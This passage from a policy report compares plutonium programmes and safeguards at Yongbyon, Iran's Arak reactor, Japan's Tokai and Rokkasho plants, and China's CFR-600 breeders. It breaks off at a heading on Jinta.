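Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a later agreement, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. The IAEA has since followed the site mainly through satellite images. North Korea no longer describes its programme as energy research. In September 2025 its mission in Vienna said the agency had "no legal right" to interfere in a nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026).

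Most of the recent growth is in enrichment. An IAEA report of 28 August 2026, described in ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. By late October, North Korea had also finished the exterior of an extension to the first plant.

North Korea has also built its own small light-water reactor. In late 2023 the IAEA (2023) reported warm water flowing from its cooling system, which indicated that the reactor had started up. It stopped between August and November 2025. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, said in March 2026 that it appeared to be running again, but in November he said it had been operating since April, so there may have been another pause. The case for light-water reactors in 1994 rested largely on foreign fuel and on inspectors at each refuelling. This reactor has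 no inspectors, and its fuel presumably comes from North Korea's own enrichment plants.

The 5-megawatt graphite reactor that inspectors first saw in 1992 is probably still running. Grossi told the Board on 18 November 2026 that it was in its seventh irradiation cycle, after which operators would remove the fuel for reprocessing, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). In March, he had said in remarks quoted by India Strategic that the Radiochemical Laboratory operated from January to September 2025 and probably reprocessed the sixth cycle's fuel. The EU statement of September 2026 also mentions the laboratory's continued operation, but not whether another reprocessing campaign had begun.

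The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the 2025 campaign yielded 4 to 6 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. The institute, a private research group in Washington, calls the amount uncertain and bases its range on what a reactor of that age could plausibly have made. Satellite images can show that the plant is producing steam, but not how much plutonium it produces.

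## Iran: the Arak reactor, redesigned and then bombed

Unlike the reactor at Yongbyon, the research reactor at Khondab, near the city of Arak in central Iran, has never made plutonium, because Iran never finished building it. Foreign governments still spent more than a decade trying to limit what it might produce. In 2015 six of them agreed with Iran to redesign the reactor, and in June 2025 Israel bombed it.

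A separate plant on the same site makes heavy water, which the reactor needs as a moderator. The plant holds no declared nuclear material and was running years before the reactor was due to start. News reports often confuse the plant with the reactor. Israel hit both in 2025, but the damage the IAEA confirmed at Khondab in March 2026 was to the heavy-water plant.

### Iran's stated purpose and the reasons for doubt

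Iran said it wanted the reactor to make isotopes for treating cancer and other illnesses, according to Ynetnews' *US experts propose modifying Iran's Arak plant to reduce bomb threat*. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its atomic energy organisation, said scientists would also test nuclear fuel and materials there. Iran did need isotopes, and was importing some from Russia to supplement the output of the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied under Atoms for Peace.

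The United States saw no need for the Arak reactor in a civilian programme. *A Win-Win Solution for Iran’s Arak Reactor* (2014), by Ahmad, von Hippel and two other Princeton physicists, gives technical grounds for doubt: a reactor running on natural uranium uses nearly all its spare neutrons to make plutonium, which leaves few for making isotopes. Countries that mainly want isotopes tend to choose light-water reactors. Eight of nine medium-sized isotope reactors begun since 1980 were of that kind. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered in 2005 to help Iran obtain a light-water reactor. By 2014 Iran was planning to build one in addition to the Arak reactor, for much the same purposes.

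India, Israel and Pakistan had all made weapons plutonium in similar reactors, and India's CIRUS was about the same size as Arak.

Iran's secrecy made matters worse. According to NTI's *Arak Nuclear Complex*, a history of the site, Iran secretly approached at least four suppliers for a heavy-water reactor in the 1990s, without success. The heavy-water plant remained secret until an exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Iran kept inspectors away from the reactor for a year from August 2008, and after workers completed the dome, satellite images could no longer show the construction inside. When inspectors returned, they found that the building matched Iran's declared design.

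The suppliers' refusals help to explain why Iran built the reactor itself and chose natural uranium, which made it independent of foreign fuel. That independence was a weaker reason for the choice than it had been for Canada, because Iran was also developing enrichment and could expect to make its own enriched fuel. But a light-water reactor would have carried a different risk, because modern research reactors of that type generally use uranium enriched to almost 20 percent, and foreign governments did not want Iran to have a reason to make more of it.

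Iran also had no known way to separate plutonium in quantity. Its scientists had experimented with separation in the 1990s, but Ahmad and colleagues saw no evidence of a reprocessing plant, and Iran repeatedly said it did not intend to build one. Its Russian-built power station at Bushehr would hold far more plutonium than Arak, although Russia had agreed to take back the spent fuel. The original Arak project therefore looks more like hedging than a decision to make weapons. Outsiders could not be sure, since a government that had decided to make weapons might well have built the reactor before a reprocessing plant.

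### What the 2015 deal changed

A similar problem had been solved through design before, in Algeria. In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there and estimated that it might make 10 to 13 kg of plutonium a year. China explained that the reactor would have less power than the United States had assumed and would use enriched fuel, which reduced the estimate to slightly under 1 kg. The reactor was also to come under safeguards, and the crisis ended.

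Ahmad and colleagues proposed similar changes at Arak. Enriched fuel contains less uranium-238 for the same amount of uranium-235, so a reactor using it makes less plutonium and has more neutrons available for making isotopes. In an interim deal of November 2013, Iran had already agreed to pause construction. Hickey (2021) recalls that the demand for this pause had delayed the deal.

In July 2015, Iran reached the final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran agreed to remove the vessel that would have held the reactor's core and fill it with concrete. It would then rebuild the reactor to use low-enriched fuel, to a design the other parties had approved, and send all the spent fuel abroad. For 15 years Iran would not reprocess spent fuel or build a plant that could, and it said it did not intend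 to reprocess after that either. It could keep only a limited stock of heavy water.

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The resolution reaffirms the right of NPT members to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The redesign was consistent with that right because Iran would still get a working research reactor. The earlier demand to scrap the reactor had failed.

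Published estimates of the reactor's annual plutonium output vary somewhat. Iran had not released the full original design, so the Princeton group used a reconstruction by Norwegian researchers based on Iranian publications. *A Conversion Proposal for Iran's IR-40 Reactor with Reduced Plutonium Production* (Ahmad and Glaser, 2015) estimated the effect of changing only the fuel. Salehi gave Iran's own figures during the negotiations, as reported in the Jerusalem Post's *Iran to cut plutonium creation capability*.

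| Estimate | Original design, per year | Redesign, per year | Which redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Glaser | 7–9 kg | Under 1 kg | Their proposal |
| Salehi, 2014 | 9–10 kg | Under 1 kg | Iran's offer during the talks |
| Assessment of the final deal | 6–8 kg | Just over 1 kg | The agreed design |

By any of these estimates, the original reactor would have made roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year. The redesigned one would have needed most of a decade to make that much, and under the deal its spent fuel would have left Iran long before then.

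### Which changes could Iran reverse?

The disabled core was the hardest change to reverse. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed the vessel and made it unusable, so returning to the original design would have required a new one. Replacing it may have been easier than it seemed. In 2019 Salehi told Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the vessel before filling the old ones with concrete.

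The change of fuel was easier to reverse. Jones, a critic of the Obama administration's approach, argued that any solution at Arak had to address the possibility that Iran would convert the reactor back. Ahmad and colleagues thought inspectors would quickly notice an attempt, because Iran would first have to make a large amount of new fuel and load it into the reactor. Their argument is convincing as long as inspectors have access.

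The remaining terms were promises about future conduct. Iran never had to keep its promise to ship spent fuel abroad, because the reactor never produced any. Nothing physical stopped Iran from building a reprocessing plant later, although the deal's extra inspections improved the chances of finding one.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments in stages, and in February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, along with the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost track of Iran's heavy-water production and stocks, and according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it will never be able to reconstruct the missing record.

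However, Iran does not appear to have gone back to the original design. It had signed a contract with a Chinese company in 2017 for help with the redesign, and inspectors continued to visit the building. In late 2024, Iran still expected the reactor to start operating in 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024).

The redesign outlasted most of the agreement. The concrete was probably one reason, but Iran also had less need for plutonium because it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. A government without that alternative might have tried harder to restore the original reactor.

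### The attacks of June 2025 and March 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the fighting lasted until 24 June. American aircraft bombed three enrichment-related sites, but Israel carried out the strike on Khondab. On 19 June the IAEA reported damage to the reactor. In a statement quoted by the Cyprus Mail, the agency explained that the strike released no radiation because the reactor was unfinished and contained no nuclear material. The IAEA at first saw no damage to the heavy-water plant, but then corrected its assessment and reported damage to key buildings. It later concluded that the plant had been operating before the attack and was no longer operating.

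The Israeli military said it wanted to prevent Iran from restoring the reactor for weapons use. A reasonable argument for striking before the reactor started was that bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material. The deal's promises had also largely lapsed by then. But if Iran was building the agreed design, Israel destroyed a reactor that would have made about 1 kg of plutonium a year. What the strike achieved therefore depends mainly on whether Iran would have converted the reactor back, and there is no published evidence that it was preparing to.

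The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 27 March Iran's atomic energy organisation reported strikes on the Khondab "Heavy Water Complex" and on a uranium-ore processing plant, according to Rising (2026). Israel claimed responsibility. Two days later the IAEA confirmed from satellite images that the heavy-water production plant was severely damaged and "no longer operational".

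Some news organisations then reported that the reactor had been destroyed. MIA's *IAEA says Iran's Khondab reactor badly damaged, no longer operational* (2026) names the reactor in its headline but quotes the IAEA's finding about the heavy-water plant. Al Arabiya's *Iran's heavy water production plant no longer operational, IAEA says* correctly names the plant in its headline but switches between the plant and the reactor in its text. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026) correctly names the plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, places the reactor's known damage in June 2025 and lists only the heavy-water plant as damaged at Khondab in March 2026.

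Israel called the heavy-water plant it struck in March a "key plutonium production site for nuclear weapons". This was misleading, because a heavy-water plant produces no plutonium and the reactor it served was already damaged. Israel also said that Iran had been trying to rebuild the plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Key Iranian heavy water plant offline after IDF strike* (2026). The IAEA's statements neither confirm nor rule this out. It reported in September 2025 that the plant had not operated since the June attack, and in March it described the plant as "no longer operational". That could mean that Iran had repaired the plant in between, or that it was still out of use.

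### What the IAEA can no longer verify

Inspectors last entered the reactor on 14 May 2025. That July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran report more fully on its uranium. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

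Security Council resolutions that came back into force in autumn 2025 require Iran to stop all work on heavy water and reprocessing. In June 2026 the IAEA could not confirm that Iran had stopped. On reprocessing, the agency was unsure about three existing facilities, including the laboratory used for the experiments of the 1990s. It reported no sign of new plutonium separation at any of the three, but its inspectors had not been able to check.

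The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) describes a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring". The main exception is Bushehr, which inspectors visited from 1 to 3 June 2026. This exception is important because Bushehr's spent fuel contains far more plutonium than there is at any other known site in Iran. By contrast, the IAEA cannot establish where Iran's highly enriched uranium is now.

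Later that month the United States and Iran agreed to end the war. In the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme until the two governments reached a final deal. The memorandum does not mention the reactor, plutonium or reprocessing. Rebuilding at Khondab would presumably break the promise, but the text does not define the status quo, and no inspector has recorded the site's condition since the attacks.

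No final deal has followed. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said two weeks earlier that he saw no need to meet the Americans at that stage. The IAEA reported on 13 November that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

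### Osirak and the case for bombing reactors

Israel had already bombed two other reactors that had not yet started up, one in Iraq and one in Syria. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad under IAEA safeguards, which France had supplied for peaceful purposes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". The Security Council condemned the attack, and Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, regarded it as an attack on safeguards as well.

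Historians still argue over whether the raid slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. The raid's defenders point to signs of military interest before 1981. Iraq had reportedly first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type better suited to making plutonium, and it had bought equipment from Italy for handling irradiated fuel. After losing Osirak, Iraq had to develop uranium enrichment largely from scratch, and it still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israelis for making his job easier.

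Critics answer that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. It was a light-water reactor, and French technicians were due to work there for years, with inspectors also visiting. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied the Iraqi programme through its scientists and documents, argues that Iraq was drifting towards a weapons option before the raid but had no firm plan. After the raid, Saddam backed a secret enrichment programme that employed thousands of people by the end of the decade. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led it, has said the raid prompted it.

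Jafar and his colleagues had some reason to describe their earlier work as peaceful. The critics also put a lot of trust in inspectors who later missed enrichment work at the same nuclear centre, although watching a declared reactor is easier than finding a hidden laboratory. There is fairly strong evidence that the raid made Iraq's effort larger and more secret. There is much weaker evidence that it brought Iraq closer to a bomb than it would have been with Osirak intact, because the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

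Iraq is an imperfect guide to Iran. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq in 1981, like Syria when Israel bombed its unfinished reactor in 2007, depended on one main facility, whereas Iran had several. Iran had also mastered enrichment long before the strike on Arak, so the bombing could not push it from plutonium to uranium, as the Osirak raid may have pushed Iraq. After the Osirak raid, Iraq continued to admit inspectors to its declared sites while it worked on enrichment in secret, whereas Iran has openly shut them out of the bombed sites. Reuters reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is.

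## Japan: separating plutonium without a weapons programme

Japan has far more plutonium than the Arak reactor could have made in centuries, and it is already separated. Japan holds about 9.9 tonnes on its own territory, more than 1,200 significant quantities, and owns another 34.5 tonnes in Britain and France. No other country without nuclear weapons has a stock nearly as large.

Japan is also unusually open about its plutonium. It has an Additional Protocol in force, and in June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). It is puzzling that Japan follows the rules yet plans to separate more plutonium when it has struggled to use what it has.

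### Energy, waste and a promise to Aomori

Japan imports most of its energy, and the 1973 oil embargo made that dependence alarming. Like France, it put its hopes in breeder reactors. In 1979 the science minister, Iwazo Kaneko, told American negotiators that it was "essential" to make maximum use of plutonium, according to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). Ryukichi Imai, a nuclear executive who advised the Foreign Ministry, had conceded in 1977 that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel, but he still wanted Japan to master the technology for later use.

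Japan never built the commercial breeder reactors it had planned. The prototype, Monju, ran for only 250 days in more than 20 years, and the government decided in 2016 to close it. Japan instead uses MOX fuel in ordinary light-water reactors, four of which now run on it. This saves some uranium, but the benefit is small for such an expensive programme.

Waste is now probably the stronger motive. In December 2025 the cooling pools at 17 power stations held more than 15,400 tonnes of spent fuel and were nearly 80 percent full, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, an Associated Press story. A reprocessing plant gives the utilities somewhere to send that fuel. Aomori, the northern prefecture where the large Rokkasho plant is located, agreed to accept spent fuel as raw material for reprocessing, not to become a waste dump. Under a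 1998 agreement, if the project ran into serious trouble, the operator would have to take measures that include removing the fuel. A government that cancelled Rokkasho might therefore have to find room for some 3,000 tonnes of returned fuel.

Japan could instead store the fuel in dry casks and eventually bury it without reprocessing, an option some experts want the government to consider. Reprocessing also requires a burial site, because it leaves highly radioactive waste. Japan has not chosen a site for that waste either (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

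### The 1977 dispute over Tokai

Japan's first reprocessing plant, a pilot plant at Tokai on the coast north-east of Tokyo, was almost ready to start when Jimmy Carter became US president in January 1977. Carter, who had campaigned on the dangers of plutonium, deferred commercial reprocessing at home indefinitely and asked other countries to pause too. This dismayed the Japanese, whom Washington had earlier encouraged to reprocess. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the matter a "life and death" issue for Japan. The United States had supplied the fuel, and under an existing agreement both governments had to determine that safeguards could work at Tokai before the plant could process it.

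That July, *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) gave Carter three choices. (Gerard Smith, now Carter's negotiator, had advised Dulles on reactors in the 1950s.) The first was to let Tokai run as designed, with a limited amount of fuel, as a trial of better safeguards. This would cost about $15 million and delay the plant by up to six months. The second was to let the plant process about 70 tons of fuel as designed and then require an experiment with "coprocessing", which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium. The third was to forbid Tokai to start until engineers had converted it to coprocessing. The second and third choices might each cost up to about $400 million, including interest on idle facilities.

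The officials recommended the middle course. They expected Japan to see the strictest option as discrimination, since Washington was not asking the Europeans to coprocess. They also admitted that none of the options would achieve much. Coprocessing offered only a modest benefit, and "even technically perfect safeguards cannot fully meet the problems posed by reprocessing", because a government could always end the safeguards.

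Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, warned Carter that stopping the plant would damage relations with Japan, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003). Carter accepted the recommendation, and the two governments reached a compromise in September. Japan agreed to postpone major steps towards a larger plant. It also offered to delay a facility for converting Tokai's product into pure plutonium oxide, although it had already paid a German firm $5 million of the $15 million price.

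American officials then argued about how much plutonium would be separated. In 1980 Gerald Oplinger, of the National Security Council staff, warned that three plants planned in Japan and Western Europe would "more than swamp" the needs of every breeder research programme in the world. Another official had calculated that Japan would have a surplus by 1990. Even a Japanese research institute concluded that the country did not need a second plant. The Reagan administration nonetheless gave Japan long-term advance consent to reprocess, under an agreement that Congress approved in 1988. South Korea has since cited that agreement in asking for equal rights.

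Japan accumulated a surplus of plutonium, as expected. The American records from this period seen by the National Security Archive contain no discussion of whether anyone in the Japanese government wanted a bomb. American officials worried more about the precedent, because Brazil, Pakistan or India could ask for the same treatment.

### The stock and the plan for Rokkasho

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025. About 21.7 tonnes were in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France, where Japanese utilities had paid state companies to reprocess their fuel. The British share is hard to use because Britain has closed the factory that would have made it into MOX. Of the 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 3.8 were at reprocessing plants and 3.9 at a fuel factory. Most of the rest was in fresh fuel at reactors. Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium in 2025, but it received 1.3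 tonnes from France as MOX for the Takahama power station.

The government's stated principle is "not possessing plutonium without specific purposes". In July 2018, reportedly after pressure from the United States and China, the government promised to reduce the country's plutonium stock, which was about 48 tonnes in 2017. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which reviews the utilities' plans each year, expects the stock to fall slightly and then rise.

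| Fiscal year | Separated (tonnes) | Used (tonnes) | Stock at year end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | Up to 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | Up to 1.4 | 0 | Up to 45.0 |

The increase would come from the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a company owned largely by the utilities, once hoped to finish it in 1997. Under the company's plan of 28 January 2026, the plant will separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*. By fiscal 2030 it would process 400 tonnes of fuel a year, half its design capacity, and separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. A neighbouring factory would make its first MOX that year.

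Given the plant's history, these dates may slip again. If they hold, Japan will have to use plutonium more than four times as fast as it expects to in 2026 to keep its stock from growing. The commission accepts a temporary rise in the stock, because plutonium takes about four years to get from Rokkasho to a power station as fuel. It has asked the companies to keep supply and demand in balance, but the utilities' published plans stop at fiscal 2028, before the plant is due to reach 3.2 tonnes a year.

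### Why large plants strain the accounts

The measurement errors at a reprocessing plant grow with the amount of material it handles. If Rokkasho separated 3.2 tonnes of plutonium in a year and the measurements had an uncertainty of 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 32 kg, or four significant quantities. An inspector who found 8 kg missing could not tell from the accounts alone whether someone had taken it.

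Only a larger loss would raise a reliable alarm. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) describes a measure that the IAEA once used, the smallest loss that inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting while keeping the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. If errors follow a normal distribution, that loss is about 3.3 times the uncertainty, which in the example above is about 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that this loss would be 246 kg for Rokkasho at full capacity with one stocktaking a year. The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month.

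Better instruments and more frequent stocktaking reduce these figures, and the IAEA's approach at Rokkasho calls for checking the material in process about every ten days. But in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a review for the US Department of Energy, Ehinger and Johnson (2009) acknowledge that measurement alone could never reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a plant of this size. The IAEA therefore also tries to confirm that the operator is running the plant as declared.

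For this purpose it installed about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, which track the material from the arrival of spent fuel to the final mixed powder. Seals show whether anyone has opened a store or tampered with an instrument. During construction, inspectors checked the plant against its drawings and scanned its rooms with lasers so they could look for later changes. A laboratory on the site analyses samples, which avoids the delay of sending them to Austria.

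Inspectors also spend a lot of time in these plants. At Tokai, the IAEA kept an inspector on each of the three daily shifts whenever the plant was running. Ehinger and Johnson describe the equipment at Rokkasho as a large financial burden, and they consider well-trained inspectors more important than all of it.

Cameras and inspectors can reveal a diversion too small to show in the accounts, because it would involve undeclared movements or operations. They are a good reason to trust a plant more than its accounts alone would justify, but the added chance of detection is hard to quantify, especially from outside the IAEA. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of reprocessing, suggests that the IAEA may have dropped its old standard to hide how poor the accounting was.

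### The discrepancies at Tokai

The first serious mismatch in plutonium figures at Japan's older plants occurred at a factory in Tokai that made MOX fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, engineers noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the glove boxes, the sealed chambers where staff handle it. The designers had expected about 25 kg to collect there, but by 1994 about 70 kg had.

Instruments showed that the powder was there but could measure the amount only to within about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to open the boxes and measure the material directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the matter public in May 1994.

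A Foreign Ministry spokesman told reporters that the plutonium was "not 'missing' at all," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. Jinzaburo Takagi, a leading Japanese critic of nuclear power, also doubted that anyone had diverted it, but he thought other countries might suspect Japan if the IAEA could not locate it exactly. The operator shut the factory and spent about $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996, two and a half years after the spokesman's statement, it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which showed that he had been essentially right.

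The Tokai reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In January 2003 the government announced that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received, or nearly 26 significant quantities. The expected amount came from the power companies' calculations of how much plutonium their reactors had made, so an error in those calculations alone could create a shortfall.

By April the government had explained 147 kg of it. About 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed and 12 kg had stuck to the metal tubes that once held the fuel. That left 59 kg unexplained, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The science ministry's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (MEXT, 2003) puts the remainder at 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considers reasonable given errors in measurement and calculation. The ministry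 also concedes that the correction took too long.

The IAEA endorsed the revised figures and said it remained confident that nobody had diverted material. Its own sampling had helped to expose the problem. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency told Japan in 1998 that its samples of the liquid waste gave different results from the operator's. Lyman questions how the ministry could state the corrections so precisely when waste and old fuel tubes are so hard to measure. This is a fair doubt about the bookkeeping, but no one has produced evidence of a theft or a secret transfer. The 59 kg is about what one would expect from a 1 percent error, but accounts with that margin of error cannot alone prove that all of it exists only on paper.

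A third error was an omission, not a mistake in measurement. In March 2011, just as the Fukushima accident began, engineers loaded MOX containing 640 kg of plutonium into a reactor at Genkai, but the reactor did not restart. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014) that officials had left this unused plutonium, equal to 80 significant quantities, out of the public declarations for 2011 and 2012. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2014) restored it in the next annual report. The declarations are voluntary and separate from the safeguards accounts, so the omission did not mean that inspectors had lost track of the fuel.

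Recent discrepancies have been small. For 2025 the Cabinet Office reports 3.2 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at the reprocessing plants. But neither plant separated any plutonium that year, and accurate accounting will be much harder once Rokkasho is running.

### Could anyone use this plutonium in a weapon?

Japan's plutonium is not weapons-grade. About a third of the plutonium held in Japan consists of isotopes other than plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the two that readily sustain a chain reaction. Defenders of Japan's programme often argue that its plutonium is the wrong kind for bombs, but an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat in February 1977 that this common belief was wrong, according to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013).

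The US Department of Energy published the same conclusion in 1997 and said it applied to countries with little weapons experience as well as to advanced ones. American officials cite a 1962 test in Nevada as evidence. The government disclosed in 1977 that the device had used reactor-grade plutonium and had worked. In 1994 it added that the yield was below 20 kilotons and that Britain had supplied the plutonium.

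The test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in 1962 American officials used "reactor-grade" for everything that was not weapons-grade. The intermediate fuel-grade category came later. The exact composition of the tested plutonium is still secret, but British reactors of the time generally ran their fuel to a much lower burnup than Japan's light-water reactors do, so it may well have been better suited to weapons than Japan's plutonium. The department's conclusion also draws on the knowledge of the American weapons laboratories, so it does not depend on this one test. Outsiders cannot check that knowledge, but the IAEA's single 8 kg threshold for both grades is consistent with the conclusion.

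The nuclear industry's main argument is that reactor-grade plutonium is a poor choice for weapons. It is harder to handle and makes a less dependable weapon, and no country is known to have built an arsenal from it. Governments that wanted plutonium bombs have generally made better material. This is a good argument about a government starting from nothing, but it is less reassuring about Japan, which would be choosing between a stock it already had and better material it would still have to make.

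### Is Japan hedging?

Japan has much of the ability that hedging requires. In 1974 American intelligence agencies estimated that it could produce weapons within a few years and was keeping the possibility "open". They disagreed about how likely Japan was to build them. The CIA and two other agencies thought it highly unlikely unless American security guarantees collapsed and a serious threat to Japan emerged.

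The best evidence that some Japanese leaders valued the option of building nuclear weapons is their own statements. In a 1969 policy paper, Foreign Ministry officials recommended that Japan forgo nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued for keeping nuclear power stations partly because they would let Japan build a warhead quickly. He called this a tacit deterrent, but said he did not think Japan needed the weapons themselves.

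Japan has officially rejected nuclear weapons since the 1960s, when Prime Minister Eisaku Sato pledged that the country would not possess them, make them or allow them on its territory. Memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have made that pledge popular. A secret study for the government in the late 1960s concluded that building a bomb would do Japan serious diplomatic and political harm. The pledge is only a statement of intent, though, and a government could make it sincerely while keeping the option to build weapons later.

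The way Japan has run the programme is more informative. More than three-quarters of its plutonium is in Europe, where it would be of little use in an emergency, and Japan has it made into fuel before bringing it home. A government that mainly wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly would have had reason to bring the plutonium back sooner, in a form easier to use in weapons, and to accept fewer inspectors.

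The size of Japan's plutonium stock is poor evidence of hedging, though it is what alarms the country's critics most. A few hundred kilograms would be enough for a weapons option, and Tokai had separated 6.9 tonnes by 2003, so more plutonium from Rokkasho would add almost nothing to that option. Full cooling pools, the agreement with Aomori and ministries' reluctance to write off decades of spending explain the Rokkasho plant much better.

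Some politicians and officials therefore probably saw hedging as a benefit of the programme, and it may have made them more willing to pay for it. There is much less evidence that hedging was the reason for reprocessing. Whatever the original reason, Japan's neighbours have to plan for what a future government might do with the separated plutonium. Japan could reduce that worry without giving up reprocessing by running Rokkasho only as fast as Japanese reactors use the plutonium.

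## China: breeder reactors during a weapons build-up

China, unlike Japan, has nuclear weapons and is making more of them. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) puts China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was in the low 200s. Over the same period China has been building breeder reactors and reprocessing plants that it describes as civilian.

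China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so it chooses which facilities to offer for inspection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists China's Additional Protocol as partial. Outsiders therefore rely on satellite images, purchasing documents and conversations with Chinese specialists. Hui Zhang, a Chinese nuclear physicist at Harvard's Belfer Center, has published much of this research.

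### Two breeders at Xiapu

The two CFR-600 reactors stand on the coast of Fujian province, and each should generate 600 megawatts. Like India's breeder at Kalpakkam, a CFR-600 has a uranium blanket in which plutonium builds up, and that plutonium can be weapons-grade.

Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, reports that the first CFR-600 began trial operation around mid-2023. Chinese sources say it joined the grid in early 2024 and passed a week-long test at full power. In December 2025, however, the Pentagon thought this reactor was probably still undergoing tests. The second probably started trial operation in autumn 2026, though the government has not announced it.

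Cooling water is the main visible sign of operation. In *Analyzing China’s Plutonium Holdings*, a Sasakawa Peace Foundation study, Kobayashi (2025) estimates that such a reactor needs about 50 tonnes of seawater a second, enough for the outflow to be visible in satellite images. He found that the flow from the first reactor began in summer 2023 but stopped at times, and inferred that the reactor was not yet in full operation. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China’s Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* cautions that the water could also come from a long test of the cooling system.

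Heat is better evidence, because a working reactor warms the water it discharges. The verification group VERTIC analysed thermal images from October 2026 and found them consistent with the second reactor operating. But Zhang points out that both reactors discharge through the same outlet, so the temperature alone cannot show which one is running. The case that the second reactor has started therefore depends mostly on his unnamed Chinese sources.

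### Steam over Jinta

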